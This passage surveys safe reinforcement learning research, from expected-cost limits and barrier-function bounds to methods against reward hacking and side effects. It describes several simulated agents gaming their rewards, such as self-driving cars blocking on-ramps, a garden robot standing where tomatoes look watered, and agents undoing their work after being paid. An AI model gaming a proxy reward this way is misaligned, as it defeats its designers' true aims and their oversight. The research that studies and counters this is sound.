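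A problem that maximises expected reward under an expected-cost limit is a constrained Markov decision process, which *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) describes as the standard approach to safe reinforcement learning. The limit has the form

E[Σ γ^t c(x(t), u(t))] ≤ d

where c is the cost of a step, d is the budget and γ is the discount factor. According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one reason for its popularity is that the cost has the same mathematical structure as the reward. A program can thus estimate both in the same way. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a stricter version in which the total cost must stay within the budget on every run, not just on average.

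Averaging can also hide violations during training. If researchers add up each episode's expected cost minus its budget, episodes under budget offset those over it, and the total can be zero even when half the episodes exceeded their budget. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also describes a stricter count that adds up only the excesses.

Tail-risk limits usually rely on a quantity called conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. For a loss Z and a level α, Chapman and colleagues define it as

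CVaR_α[Z] = the minimum over t of { t + E[max(Z − t, 0)] / α }

The conditional value at risk of a continuously distributed loss is the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It equals the ordinary average at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0, so a designer can choose any degree of caution in between.

Chapman and colleagues take Z to be the worst excursion in a run. For the carriage, this is the largest value of |x| − 1, which is negative as long as the carriage stays on the rail. If CVaR_α[Z] is at most 0, the exit probability is at most α. The reverse does not hold, because CVaR also depends on distance. If half of the worst runs go ten centimetres past the end of the rail, the other half must stay at least ten centimetres inside it to keep CVaR at or below 0. Chapman and colleagues recommend this measure where small violations are inevitable but large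 ones are dangerous, or where nobody knows exactly where the boundary lies. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests limiting a robot's total collision risk in the same way.

### Discounting and late exits

Discounting makes sense for rewards that are worth more the sooner they arrive. It is harder to justify for safety, because a robot that falls after a minute is as broken as one that falls immediately.

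*Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts a permitted share of dangerous steps into a discounted budget. If at most 10 per cent of steps may be dangerous and γ is 0.99, the budget is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. This conversion assumes that dangerous steps occur evenly throughout the run. If a robot instead behaves safely for 500 steps and dangerously for the next 500, half its steps are dangerous, which is five times the permitted share. Yet the discounted cost from the start is about 0.65, well within the budget, because even the first dangerous step counts for less than 1 per cent of its full cost.

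An algorithm can reduce this problem by applying the limit from every state the robot visits, not just from the starting state. A danger then counts for more as it gets closer. But by the time it is close, the robot may already be unable to avoid leaving the safe region.

### A bound from a barrier function

For a robot with many state variables, engineers can rarely calculate the exit probability exactly. A stochastic barrier function gives them an upper limit on it instead. It is a function B of the state with the following properties:

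- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set.
- From any state x in the safe set, the average value of B at the next step is at most B(x) + c, where c is a constant.

The exit probability over N steps is then at most

B(x(0)) + cN

This B is a danger score, so its direction is opposite to that of a safety filter's barrier function h, which is positive inside the set and negative outside. If a robot starts with a low score and the score rises slowly on average, the robot can only rarely reach a score of 1.

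Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, prove a more general version of this result by induction. Let p_k(x) be the probability that a robot at x is outside the set now or leaves it within k steps. Then p_k(x) ≤ B(x) + ck.

1. Outside the set, p_k(x) is 1 and B(x) is at least 1, so the claim holds for every k. Inside the set with no steps left, p_0(x) is 0 and B(x) is at least 0, so it holds there too.
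2. Suppose the claim holds for k − 1 steps. From a state x inside the set, p_k(x) is the average of p_{k−1}(x′) over the possible next states x′. This is at most the average of B(x′) plus c(k − 1).
3. The average of B(x′) is at most B(x) + c. Adding the two gives p_k(x) ≤ B(x) + ck.

To apply this to the carriage, suppose that it starts at x = 0, that the disturbance is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, and that the motor is strong enough to re-centre the carriage at every step. The policy commands u(t) = −x(t), so the next position equals the disturbance, x(t+1) = w(t).

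The simplest choice is B(x) = x², which is at least 1 beyond either end of the rail. The average of w² is 0.25² = 0.0625, so B rises by at most 0.0625 a step. Over ten steps the bound is

0 + 10 × 0.0625 = 0.625

The ends of the rail are four standard deviations away, so the true chance of an exit is about 0.00006 at each step and 0.0006 over ten steps. The bound is valid but about a thousand times too high.

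B(x) = x⁸ gives a much lower bound than x². For a Gaussian disturbance, the average of w⁸ is 105 × 0.25⁸, or about 0.0016, which gives a bound of 0.016. The bound is lower because x⁸ stays small near the middle of the rail. Half a metre from the centre, where the carriage is in no particular danger, x⁸ is only 0.004, while x² is already 0.25. Among even powers, x¹⁶ gives the lowest bound, about 0.0047. With higher powers, the very large values of B beyond the ends of the rail begin to dominate the average, and the bound rises again.

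### Tighter bounds

A loose lower bound on the probability of staying safe can make a safe robot look dangerous. Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025) give an example in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*. A number starts between 2 and 2.3, halves at each step with a little Gaussian noise, and must avoid the band from 1.6 to 1.9. The first step takes it to between about 1.0 and 1.15, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so it jumps over the band and is almost certain to be safe. But a barrier polynomial of degree three guaranteed a safety probability of only 0.006. Raising the degree to six gave 0.108, and to ten, 0.389. Oumer and colleagues obtained tighter bounds by using several simple functions together, with weaker conditions on each.

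The shape of the safe set can cause similar trouble. *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) divides the set into cells and gives B a constant value in each. In a test on a two-dimensional system with an irregular safe set, over ten steps, a polynomial B of degree 30 guaranteed a safety probability of 0.075 after 197 seconds of computing. A neural network guaranteed 0.93 but took an hour, while the piecewise constant B guaranteed 0.93 in 69 seconds. The method works in up to eight dimensions, which is still few for a walking robot.

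Fushimi and colleagues tightened the bound on exit probability for a simulated pendulum that a motor balances upright. Their filter uses a barrier function h, with a condition that has to hold only on average. With an earlier condition, linear in h, the probability of leaving the safe region within 100 steps, which last only one second, was guaranteed to be at most 21.1 per cent. Squaring the distance of h from its maximum reduced this bound to 0.16 per cent, and using an exponential function of h reduced it to 0.10 per cent. This resembles the change from x² to x⁸ on the carriage. The designer can tighten the bound further by increasing the exponential's scale, but this also restricts the commands more.

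The bound is also loose because the same B is used for the whole run, even though a robot near the end has little time left to fail. Mazouz and colleagues (2026) use a separate function for each number of steps remaining and add up a separate c for each step. They report tighter bounds than earlier methods, including around moving obstacles.

For motion in continuous time, the basic bound becomes B(x(0)) + βT, where T is the length of the run and β is the largest average rate of increase. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions*, tighten it by letting the permitted rate fall as B rises. If the rate is at most β − αB, with α at least as large as β, the bound becomes

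1 − (1 − B(x(0))) e^(−βT)

With B(x(0)) = 0 and βT = 0.625, this lowers the bound from 0.625 to 0.465.

A failed search for a barrier function does not prove that the robot is unsafe. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that, for the continuous-time systems it covers, a suitable polynomial always exists if the true safety probability exceeds the required one by any margin. The polynomial may have a very high degree, though, so a program can fail to find it. In *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems*, Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025) give upper limits on the probability of staying inside. If the upper limit is close to the lower limit proved with a barrier function, engineers know that little of the stated risk comes from a loose proof.

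### URSA

Barrier bounds need a model, and robots that learn from experience often lack a reliable one. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) present URSA, a method for a robot to learn many skills on its own under a safety constraint. They used it to train a Unitree A1, a dog-sized, four-legged robot, in simulation and on the physical machine.

In URSA, a skill is a way of moving, described by the average of certain features over time, such as how much of the time each foot touches the ground. A single policy takes the desired skill as an extra input. For each skill z and state s, training maximises the reward subject to two constraints. The robot's movement must stay close to z, and

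C(s, z) = E[Σ γ^i c(s_{t+i})] ≤ 0

where the designers choose a cost c that is zero or negative in a hand-defined set of safe states and positive elsewhere. This is a constrained Markov decision process with a budget of zero.

URSA enforces the constraint with a weight between 0 and 1 that it learns for each state and skill. When the weight is close to 1, training optimises only for safety and not for the reward or the target skill. URSA draws new target skills from a collection of 4,096 and adds skills to the collection only from safe states. Much of the training takes place in a learned model that predicts the robot's next 15 steps, or three quarters of a second.

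For forward walking, the safe set consisted of upright postures. Training took a million steps in simulation, or five hours on the physical robot. In simulation, URSA's skills covered a range of average joint angles four times as wide as two comparison methods did. The researchers disabled joints or whole legs and let the robot try up to eight skills to find one that still worked. URSA did better than every comparison method in five of nine kinds of damage in simulation and three of five on the physical robot, though the physical results come from only two runs. With whole legs disabled in simulation, a method that learned only eight skills did better than URSA. The robot also tended to drift sideways and turn while walking, which Grillotti and colleagues attribute to a reward that did not penalise this enough.

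The safety cost in the walking experiments was

c = 0.7 − r

where r is a score for how upright the robot is, and the safe states are those with r above 0.7. The cost is negative whenever the robot is safe, so time spent upright can offset a fall. Suppose that r runs from 0 for a fallen robot to 1 for a perfectly upright one. A fallen step then costs 0.7, and an upright step earns back 0.3. URSA uses γ = 0.995. If the robot falls, lies on the ground for m steps and then stands perfectly upright for good, the constraint holds from the moment of the fall when

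0.7 (1 − 0.995^m) ≤ 0.3 × 0.995^m

This is true for any m up to 71. The robot takes 20 steps a second, so it could lie on the ground for three and a half seconds without breaking the constraint.

In a second experiment, in which the robot followed speed and turning commands, Grillotti and colleagues used a different cost, the sum of the shortfalls below 0.7 on four posture scores. This cost is never negative, so safe time cannot offset an excursion. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the expected discounted cost from a state is zero if and only if the policy guarantees safety from then on. C ≤ 0 is therefore a hard constraint in theory, but in practice a neural network estimates C. With γ = 0.995, a fall one minute ahead contributes only about 0.2 per cent of its cost, which the network's errors could easily hide.

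URSA does not state the probability that the robot will stay inside the safe region. Grillotti and colleagues report rewards, variety of movement and tracking errors, but not how often the robot fell. Their safe sets also did not account for the edge of the training area, and a person had to bring the robot back when it left.

### Assumptions and tests

A proven bound applies to the robot's model, so it can fail if the model is wrong. If the disturbance on the carriage has a standard deviation of 0.30 metres instead of 0.25, the exit probability over ten steps rises from 0.0006 to about 0.0086. The bound of 0.0047 from x¹⁶ would then be false, although the looser bound of 0.016 from x⁸ would happen to remain true.

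The bound also applies only to the stated number of steps. With B = x², the bound reaches 1 after 16 steps and gives no information beyond that. Engineers accept a time limit, Santoyo and colleagues explain, because a bound for unlimited time requires a B that never rises on average, and no such function exists on a bounded set where the noise never dies away.

The bound also depends on the starting state. If engineers know only that this state lies in some region, Santoyo and colleagues use the largest value of B there. For a carriage that may start anywhere within half a metre of the middle, the bound from x⁸ rises from 0.016 to 0.020. Mestres and colleagues instead average the exit probability over the possible starting states, so a policy that always fails from one start in 200 would meet a 1 per cent limit. Hsu and colleagues distrust chance constraints because they can hide faults of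 this kind, which a bound that holds from every starting state would expose.

Engineers can check a robot without trusting a model by running it repeatedly. If the exit probability is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no exit in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n

so n runs without an exit support an exit probability of at most about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. A single exit raises the figure to about 4.7/n.

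Fushimi and colleagues ran 200 simulations of a robot steering around an obstacle for 300 steps and saw no exits. That result supports an exit probability of at most 1.5 per cent, which is lower than their barrier bound of 3 per cent for the same task. For the pendulum, however, their bound was 0.10 per cent. Confirming that by testing alone would take about 3,000 runs without an exit, and they simulated 500. Confirming a limit of one in a million would take about three million such runs.

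The runs must also be separate trials of the same policy, under conditions like those of actual use. URSA pursues each skill for 12.5 seconds, so five hours of training on the physical A1 contain about 1,440 such periods. Even if the robot had never fallen, engineers could not put n = 1,440 into the formula, because the policy kept changing and each period began where the last one ended.

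## The case for correcting the reward or staying near a trusted policy

A robot can stay inside its safe set on every run and still fail at its job, as the carriage with the mat does. Some researchers conclude that the reward is at fault, and would either make it more trustworthy or limit how far training can change the robot's behaviour to increase it.

Singha (2026) argues in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that constraints prevent only the violations they describe. If the reward misses the true objective, a robot can still hack it while satisfying every constraint.

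Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that constraints only shift the designer's difficulty from writing a correct reward to writing correct constraints. This is less of a problem when the constraint is simple. For example, the end of a rail is much easier to describe than a clean table.

### Proxies that work until training exploits them

According to Laidlaw and colleagues, designers usually choose a score that tracks the true objective under the ordinary behaviour they imagine. One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The designers want short commutes and use average speed as the proxy. The two goals agree when everyone drives normally, but self-driving cars trained on average speed learn to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

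They therefore judge a proxy by its correlation r with the true reward under a trusted policy, such as a model of human driving, and require only that r is above zero. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy. The two rewards may differ completely for behaviour the trusted policy never shows. Far more proxies pass this test than pass the one by Skalse and colleagues, which excludes almost every imperfect proxy.

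### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of its time that it spends in each state taking each action:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[Σ γ^t × 1(state s and action a at step t)]

The last factor is 1 when the robot is in state s and takes action a, and 0 otherwise. As before, γ discounts later steps, and 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. A policy's average reward is the sum of μ(s, a) R(s, a) over all states and actions. Two policies with similar occupancy measures therefore earn similar average reward under any reward function whose values are not extreme, even if nobody can write that function down.

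Suppose the carriage spends its time wiping, travelling and dragging the mat. Wiping earns 1 point a step on both the proxy and the true reward, and travelling earns nothing on either. Dragging the mat earns 2 points a step on the proxy and nothing on the true reward.

| Policy | Wiping | Travelling | Dragging the mat | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
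| Diligent | 75% | 24% | 1% | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Mat-dragging | 25% | 49% | 26% | 0.77 | 0.25 |

The proxy cannot tell the diligent policy from the mat-dragging one. The chi-squared divergence from the trusted policy can:

χ² = Σ (μ(s, a) − μ₀(s, a))² / μ₀(s, a)

where μ₀ is the trusted policy's occupancy measure. Both policies move a quarter of their time from one activity to another, but χ² is 0.25 for the diligent policy and 6.4 for the mat-dragging one. Dividing by μ₀ makes it expensive to do often what the trusted policy does rarely. If a policy does something that the trusted policy never does, χ² is infinite.

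### The penalty and the bound

Laidlaw and colleagues train the robot to maximise

J_proxy(π) − λ √χ², with λ = σ_proxy √(1 − r²)

where σ_proxy is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the trusted policy. The better the proxy, the smaller the penalty. In the carriage example r is about 0.92 and λ about 0.20, so the diligent policy scores 0.67, the trusted policy 0.52 and the mat-dragging policy 0.27. Training now favours more wiping, and it would rather keep the trusted policy than drag the mat.

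The penalty comes from a lower bound on the true reward. Writing π₀ for the trusted policy,

[J_true(π) − J_true(π₀)] / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × { [J_proxy(π) − J_proxy(π₀)] / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²) }

The proof has three steps:

1. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the trusted policy. Subtract r times the true reward from the proxy reward. Under the trusted policy, this difference has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − r².
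2. Under a new policy, the average of the difference can rise only because the robot spends its time differently. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the rise to √((1 − r²) χ²).
3. The proxy's gain is therefore at most r times the true gain plus this amount. Rearranging gives the bound.

For the diligent policy, the bound guarantees an improvement of at least 0.16 points per step, and the actual improvement is 0.25. For the mat-dragging policy, it allows a loss of up to 0.26, and the actual loss is 0.25.

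Language model developers already use a similar penalty, but theirs compares the actions two policies would choose in the same state. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty of that kind can guarantee an improvement in true reward when one action affects later states. In their simulation of a diabetes patient, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the trusted one at each step looks almost identical by this comparison, but the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The drift does show up in the occupancy measure. Laidlaw and colleagues also prefer χ² to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual choice for language models, because the χ² penalty grows much faster as behaviour becomes less familiar.

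A realistic system has too many states to list, so the method estimates the divergence with a classifier, a neural network that learns to tell the new policy's steps from the trusted policy's. The more confidently the classifier attributes a step to the new policy, the more reward the robot loses for it. Training alternates between improving the classifier and improving the policy.

### Results in simulation

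Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on traffic, a pandemic, the diabetes patient and a version of the garden world from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, in which the robot can stand where all the tomatoes look watered. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. All the penalties are chi-squared. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands, and higher is better.

| Test | Trusted policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
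|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every policy ended up worse than the trusted one without a penalty and better than it with the occupancy penalty. A fifth test used a language model, for which the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. The chi-squared version raised the true score from 16.37 to 16.94.

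These effects are large, but the table shows each penalty at the strength that gave the best true reward. Designers who lack the true reward cannot choose the strength that way. None of the tests involved a physical robot.

### Unfamiliar behaviour and forbidden states

The main advantage of the occupancy penalty over a safe set is that nobody has to specify which states to avoid, which is why it can work against the mat. In the garden, the penalty discouraged the robot from standing in the deceptive spot because the trusted policy seldom stood there, whether or not a designer had thought of the trick.

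This approach only works if someone can supply a trusted policy. Self-driving cars can imitate human drivers, but a robot learning a new task may have nothing to imitate. The penalty would also work against URSA, a method that taught a four-legged robot many ways of walking, because URSA is designed to collect unfamiliar movements. If the trusted policy is poor, a new policy could improve on it and still perform badly.

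The penalty discourages helpful departures from the trusted policy as well as harmful ones. If a better way to clean the table needs a movement the trusted policy never makes, the bound cannot guarantee an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also constructed cases where a better policy uses only familiar states and actions, yet the bound never rises above zero. In the pandemic test, the penalised policy achieved only about a ninth of the improvement that training on the true reward did.

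A policy with a small χ² can also make a rare accident much more likely. Suppose the trusted carriage runs off the rail in one step out of 10,000, and a new policy does so ten times as often. This adds only 0.0081 to χ². By itself, this increase loses the robot about 0.018 points a step, which wiping in an extra 3 per cent of steps would more than offset. Over a ten-minute run of 600 steps, the expected number of exits rises from 0.06 to 0.6. If the true reward counts an exit as a disaster, the correct r is much lower and the bound guarantees much less. But designers who estimate r from a few thousand ordinary steps may never see an exit.

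### Optimising against the worst plausible reward

The correlation r does not identify the true reward, since many different rewards can have the same correlation with the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the robot for the worst of them:

maximise over policies π the minimum of J_R(π) over all rewards R with correlation r

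They fix the average and spread of these rewards under the trusted policy, since otherwise the minimum would have no limit. The worst reward then has an exact formula, and the problem reduces to maximising

r E − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − E²)

where E is the policy's gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations. This is another lower bound on the true improvement. It raises the guarantee for the diligent carriage from 0.16 to 0.20 points a step. For the mat-dragging carriage it gives a loss of exactly 0.25, because in that small example the worst plausible reward is the true one.

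Liu and colleagues compared their method with the occupancy penalty on the same tests. They trained the classifier for longer because they found that the original underestimated how unfamiliar some behaviour was. The worst-case scores below are in standard deviations of the reward under the trusted policy, which scores zero by construction. The garden scores exclude states and actions missing from a sample of the trusted policy's runs.

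| Test | True reward: trusted | True reward: occupancy penalty | True reward: robust | Worst case: occupancy penalty | Worst case: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Garden | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

The robust policies did better in the worst case, sometimes by a factor of thousands, but in the traffic and garden tests they earned less true reward than the policies trained with the occupancy penalty. In this comparison, the occupancy penalty failed to prevent reward hacking in the pandemic test, where its policy did worse than the trusted one.

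Every worst-case score in the table is negative, so keeping the trusted policy would have scored better on the measure that the robust method is designed to maximise. The robust policies did improve the true reward in all four tests, but the bound did not guarantee this.

Part of the gain came from the classifier. In the traffic test, policies trained with the original occupancy penalty spent about 0.04 per cent of their time on behaviour that the trusted policy never showed, where the penalty should have been infinite. Training the classifier for longer halved this share, and the robust policies showed no such behaviour. In the pandemic and glucose tests, the classifier detected none under any method, though Liu and colleagues suspect it may have missed rare cases.

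The method also depends on the assumed r. In the garden, the robust policy earned 8.24 with r set to 0.4, but only 0.13 with r at 0.1 and 0.16 with r at 0.7, far below the trusted policy's 5.96. Designers can estimate r if they can measure the true reward on a sample of the trusted policy's behaviour. Without such measurements, Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value.

A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time, acceleration and the distance between cars. This rules out implausible rewards and makes training less cautious. It gave the best true reward in the pandemic test, −9.90. Its worst-case scores in both traffic and the pandemic were positive over the proxy's features, but negative when Liu and colleagues used the true reward's features, some of which the proxy lacked. Forgetting a feature therefore causes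 much the same problem as forgetting to exclude a dangerous state.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha does without a trusted policy and instead reduces the influence of rewards that look unreliable. The method keeps five separate estimates of each action's value and collects reward scores from three annotators. With the settings in the experiments, the robot prefers the action with the highest

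V / (1 + σ_model + σ_people)

where V is the average of the five estimates, σ_model is their standard deviation and σ_people is the standard deviation of the annotators' scores. Suppose wiping has a value of 8 and a total uncertainty of 0.2, and dragging the mat has a value of 10 and a total uncertainty of 1. Their scores are 6.7 and 5, so the robot wipes. But if the photograph fools everyone and the mat's uncertainty is also 0.2, the mat scores 8.3 and wins. Singha assumes that rewards are most wrong where uncertainty is high, and the method has no defence against an error on which everybody agrees.

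The formula also fails when values are negative. An action with a value of −6 and an uncertainty of 1 scores −3, so the robot prefers it to an action with a value of −4 and no uncertainty. The proof that uncertainty always lowers an action's score covers only positive values.

The main test is a grid of 36 squares. The robot gets 10 points for reaching a goal and loses 0.1 for each step. The proxy reward also gives 4 points for a trap that the true reward penalises. By the end of training, an ordinary learning program entered the trap 16.2 times per run, and the discounting method almost never did. A version that estimated both uncertainties but didn't discount the reward entered it 13.5 times. Discounting only for disagreement among the models resulted in 4 visits, and discounting only for disagreement among the annotators resulted in 9.

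On a larger grid with three traps, the method cut trap visits over the last 100 runs by 94 per cent, from about 4,290 to 274. A learning program with a limit on expected cost made about 4,300 visits. Such a limit can help only if visiting a trap counts towards the cost.

The robot avoided the traps but seems to have rarely reached the goal. On the small grid its true return averaged −4.0, which is exactly the total for 40 steps at −0.1 each without reaching the trap or the goal. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the robot's proxy and true returns, but the reported returns, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1. On the large grid the robot's average reward was 1.23, whereas walking straight to the goal would have earned about 8.

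The annotators were simulated, and one of them gave much noisier scores in traps (standard deviation 1.0) than elsewhere (0.2), so the experiment built into the traps the signal that the method relies on. The experiment shows that discounting works when people disagree about a hack, but not how often real people would disagree.

Singha also tested simulated walking robots. On one of them, standard methods reached returns of about 350, while the discounting method stayed near 110. A separate policy trained to avoid jerky movements had a similar return of 108. Singha takes the higher returns as signs that the robots exploited the simulator, but a high return can also mean that a robot walks well.

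### What a safe set can add

These methods all deal with averages. The two bounds limit the loss in average true reward, so they allow a bad run if enough good runs offset it. Hard constraints and whole-run chance constraints instead limit how many runs may fail, and they need neither a trusted policy nor a proxy that correlates with the true reward.

A safety filter also works from the first step of training. On the small grid, the discounting method took about 200 runs to stop entering the trap. A filter could have kept the robot out from the start, but only if the designers had known where the trap was. Singha suggests combining reward discounting with constraints because they address different failures.

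For the carriage, a filter would guard the ends of the rail and an occupancy penalty would discourage dragging the mat. The vase is harder to protect. If the trusted policy occasionally knocks it over, a policy that stays close to the trusted one can do the same without penalty.

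## The case for limiting side effects as well

The carriage can stay on its rail on every run and still knock the vase off the table. Designers can't list in advance everything else a robot should leave alone. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, compare this difficulty to the frame problem, an old AI puzzle about how to state everything an action leaves unchanged.

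Some researchers therefore want a second limit that covers changes in general, including changes nobody thought of. It can't simply forbid them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of a robot that makes omelettes. A rule against irreversible changes would stop it from breaking eggs, however large the reward for the omelette. They instead subtract a charge from the reward at each step, so that the robot receives

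r − β d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward, s is the state after the robot's action, and s′ is the baseline, the state against which the designer measures side effects. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the price. At a suitable price, the charge outweighs the few seconds that a robot saves by walking through a vase, but not the reward for an omelette.

### Three measures of change

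A simple choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. This measure reaches its maximum as soon as the robot does anything irreversible, so a robot that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking more. Krakovna and colleagues saw this effect in the gridworld with a box in the way. Whichever way the robot pushes the box, the robot ends up on the other side of it and can't restore the exact starting position. The penalty was the same for both routes, so the robot took the shorter one, which wedges the box in a corner.

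Their alternative, relative reachability, counts how many states the robot has put out of reach. Let R(x; y) be the highest probability with which the robot could ever get from state x to state y. Then

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where the sum runs over all states y and |S| is their number. A discounted version also charges for states that the robot can still reach but only more slowly.

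Suppose the carriage has three possible positions and the table holds two vases, each either upright or broken. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. While both vases stand, the carriage can reach all 12. After it breaks one, it can reach only the six in which that vase is broken, so d_RR is 6/12 = 0.5. After it breaks both, it can reach only three, and d_RR is 0.75. Moving along the rail does not change d_RR, because the carriage can always move back.

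Breaking a second vase adds half as much to the penalty as breaking the first, and each further vase adds half as much as the one before. On a table with twenty vases, breaking the last one adds about a millionth. The relative reachability penalty therefore grows with the damage, but not in proportion to it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

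Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. The designer picks n auxiliary rewards, which need not have anything to do with the task. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most that the robot could collect of auxiliary reward i if it started in state s with action a, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. In the form that Turner and colleagues use, the robot receives

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

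The absolute value penalizes the robot for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Turner and colleagues reason that if an action leaves many goals as attainable as before, it probably leaves the designers' true objective as attainable too.

Suppose the carriage has two auxiliary rewards. One gives a point for each step that the first vase stands, and the other gives a point for each step that the carriage spends at the left end of the rail. The discount factor is 0.9, and the carriage starts at the right end, two steps away. If it moves one step to the left and knocks over the vase, Q falls from 10 to 1 for the first reward and rises from 7.3 to 8.1 for the second. The average size of the two changes is 4.9, so the penalty is 4.9λ. Without the accident, the same step has a penalty of 0.4λ, because it still brings the carriage closer to the left end.

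Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, begin with the reason that side effects matter. The owner may later want the robot to do something else in the same room, and a robot that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it. They add a reward for keeping future tasks possible:

r_future = β D Σ F(i) E[γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(s′))]

Each future task i is to reach a particular state, and F(i) is the probability of that task. N_i(s) and N_i(s′) are the numbers of steps the best policy for the task needs from s and from the baseline state s′. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Because of the maximum, a robot gets no reward for keeping a task possible if it would have been impossible from the baseline.

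For the table with two vases, if all 12 tasks are equally likely and γ is close to 1, the sum is 1 while both vases stand, 0.5 after one breaks and 0.25 after both do. The robot's loss equals the relative reachability penalty. Krakovna and colleagues show that the two measures always create the same incentives in deterministic environments if they use the same baseline.

### What to compare with

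Researchers have mostly considered three baselines, and each can reward bad behaviour.

| Baseline | The world it describes | What the robot may gain by doing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | As it was when the robot began | Stopping changes that other people make |
| Inaction from the start | As it would be if the robot had never acted | Undoing its own work after collecting the reward |
| Inaction from the last step | As it would be if the robot had skipped its latest action | Leaving delayed damage to happen |

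Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting state as a baseline in a small simulated sushi restaurant. A belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the robot can reach its goal just as fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With no penalty, the robot mostly left the dish alone and scored 0.8, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. With a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty measured against the starting state, it removed the dish and scored 0. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the robot avoided a penalty by preventing the meal. A carriage trained in this way might block a person who came to throw out a cracked vase.

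If the baseline is what would have happened without the robot, the customer eats the sushi there too, so the robot isn't penalised for the meal. But in another test, a vase is about to fall off the belt, and the robot earns 50 points for removing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so every step with an intact vase counts as a deviation. With several versions of the penalty, the robot took the vase off, collected its points and put the vase back on the belt. It scored 0, whereas a robot with no penalty scored 0.98. The carriage could likewise wipe up some dirt and then shake it back onto the table. Relative reachability avoids this if it ignores delays and penalises only lost options, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty to begin with.

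The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot is penalised for a change only once, when it receives the reward for it, so it gains nothing by undoing the change later. On its own, this baseline misses delayed damage. When the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it. Delayed damage can be detected by simulating the robot doing nothing for a while after each action, doing the same from the baseline state, and comparing the two futures. In the 2018 experiments, relative reachability and attainable utility both avoided the bad behaviour in all three worlds with this baseline.

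Two years later, Krakovna and colleagues recommended against it. They describe a robot that opens the front door on its way to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. Because the penalty is based on a simulated future, the robot is penalised for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it later closes it. From then on, the default outcome includes the broken vase, so the robot has no incentive to go back and close the door. It does have that incentive if the baseline is inaction from the start. To stop the robot from also putting vases back on belts, they suggest rewarding it for every moment that the task remains done instead of once for finishing it.

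They tested the future-task reward with this baseline in five small grid worlds, including the sushi restaurant. In four of them, a robot given the exactly calculated reward avoided both side effects and interference. In the fifth, a puzzle with three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. A robot using a neural network's estimate of the reward caused an average of 1.04 side effects per run there, compared with 3 for a robot without the reward.

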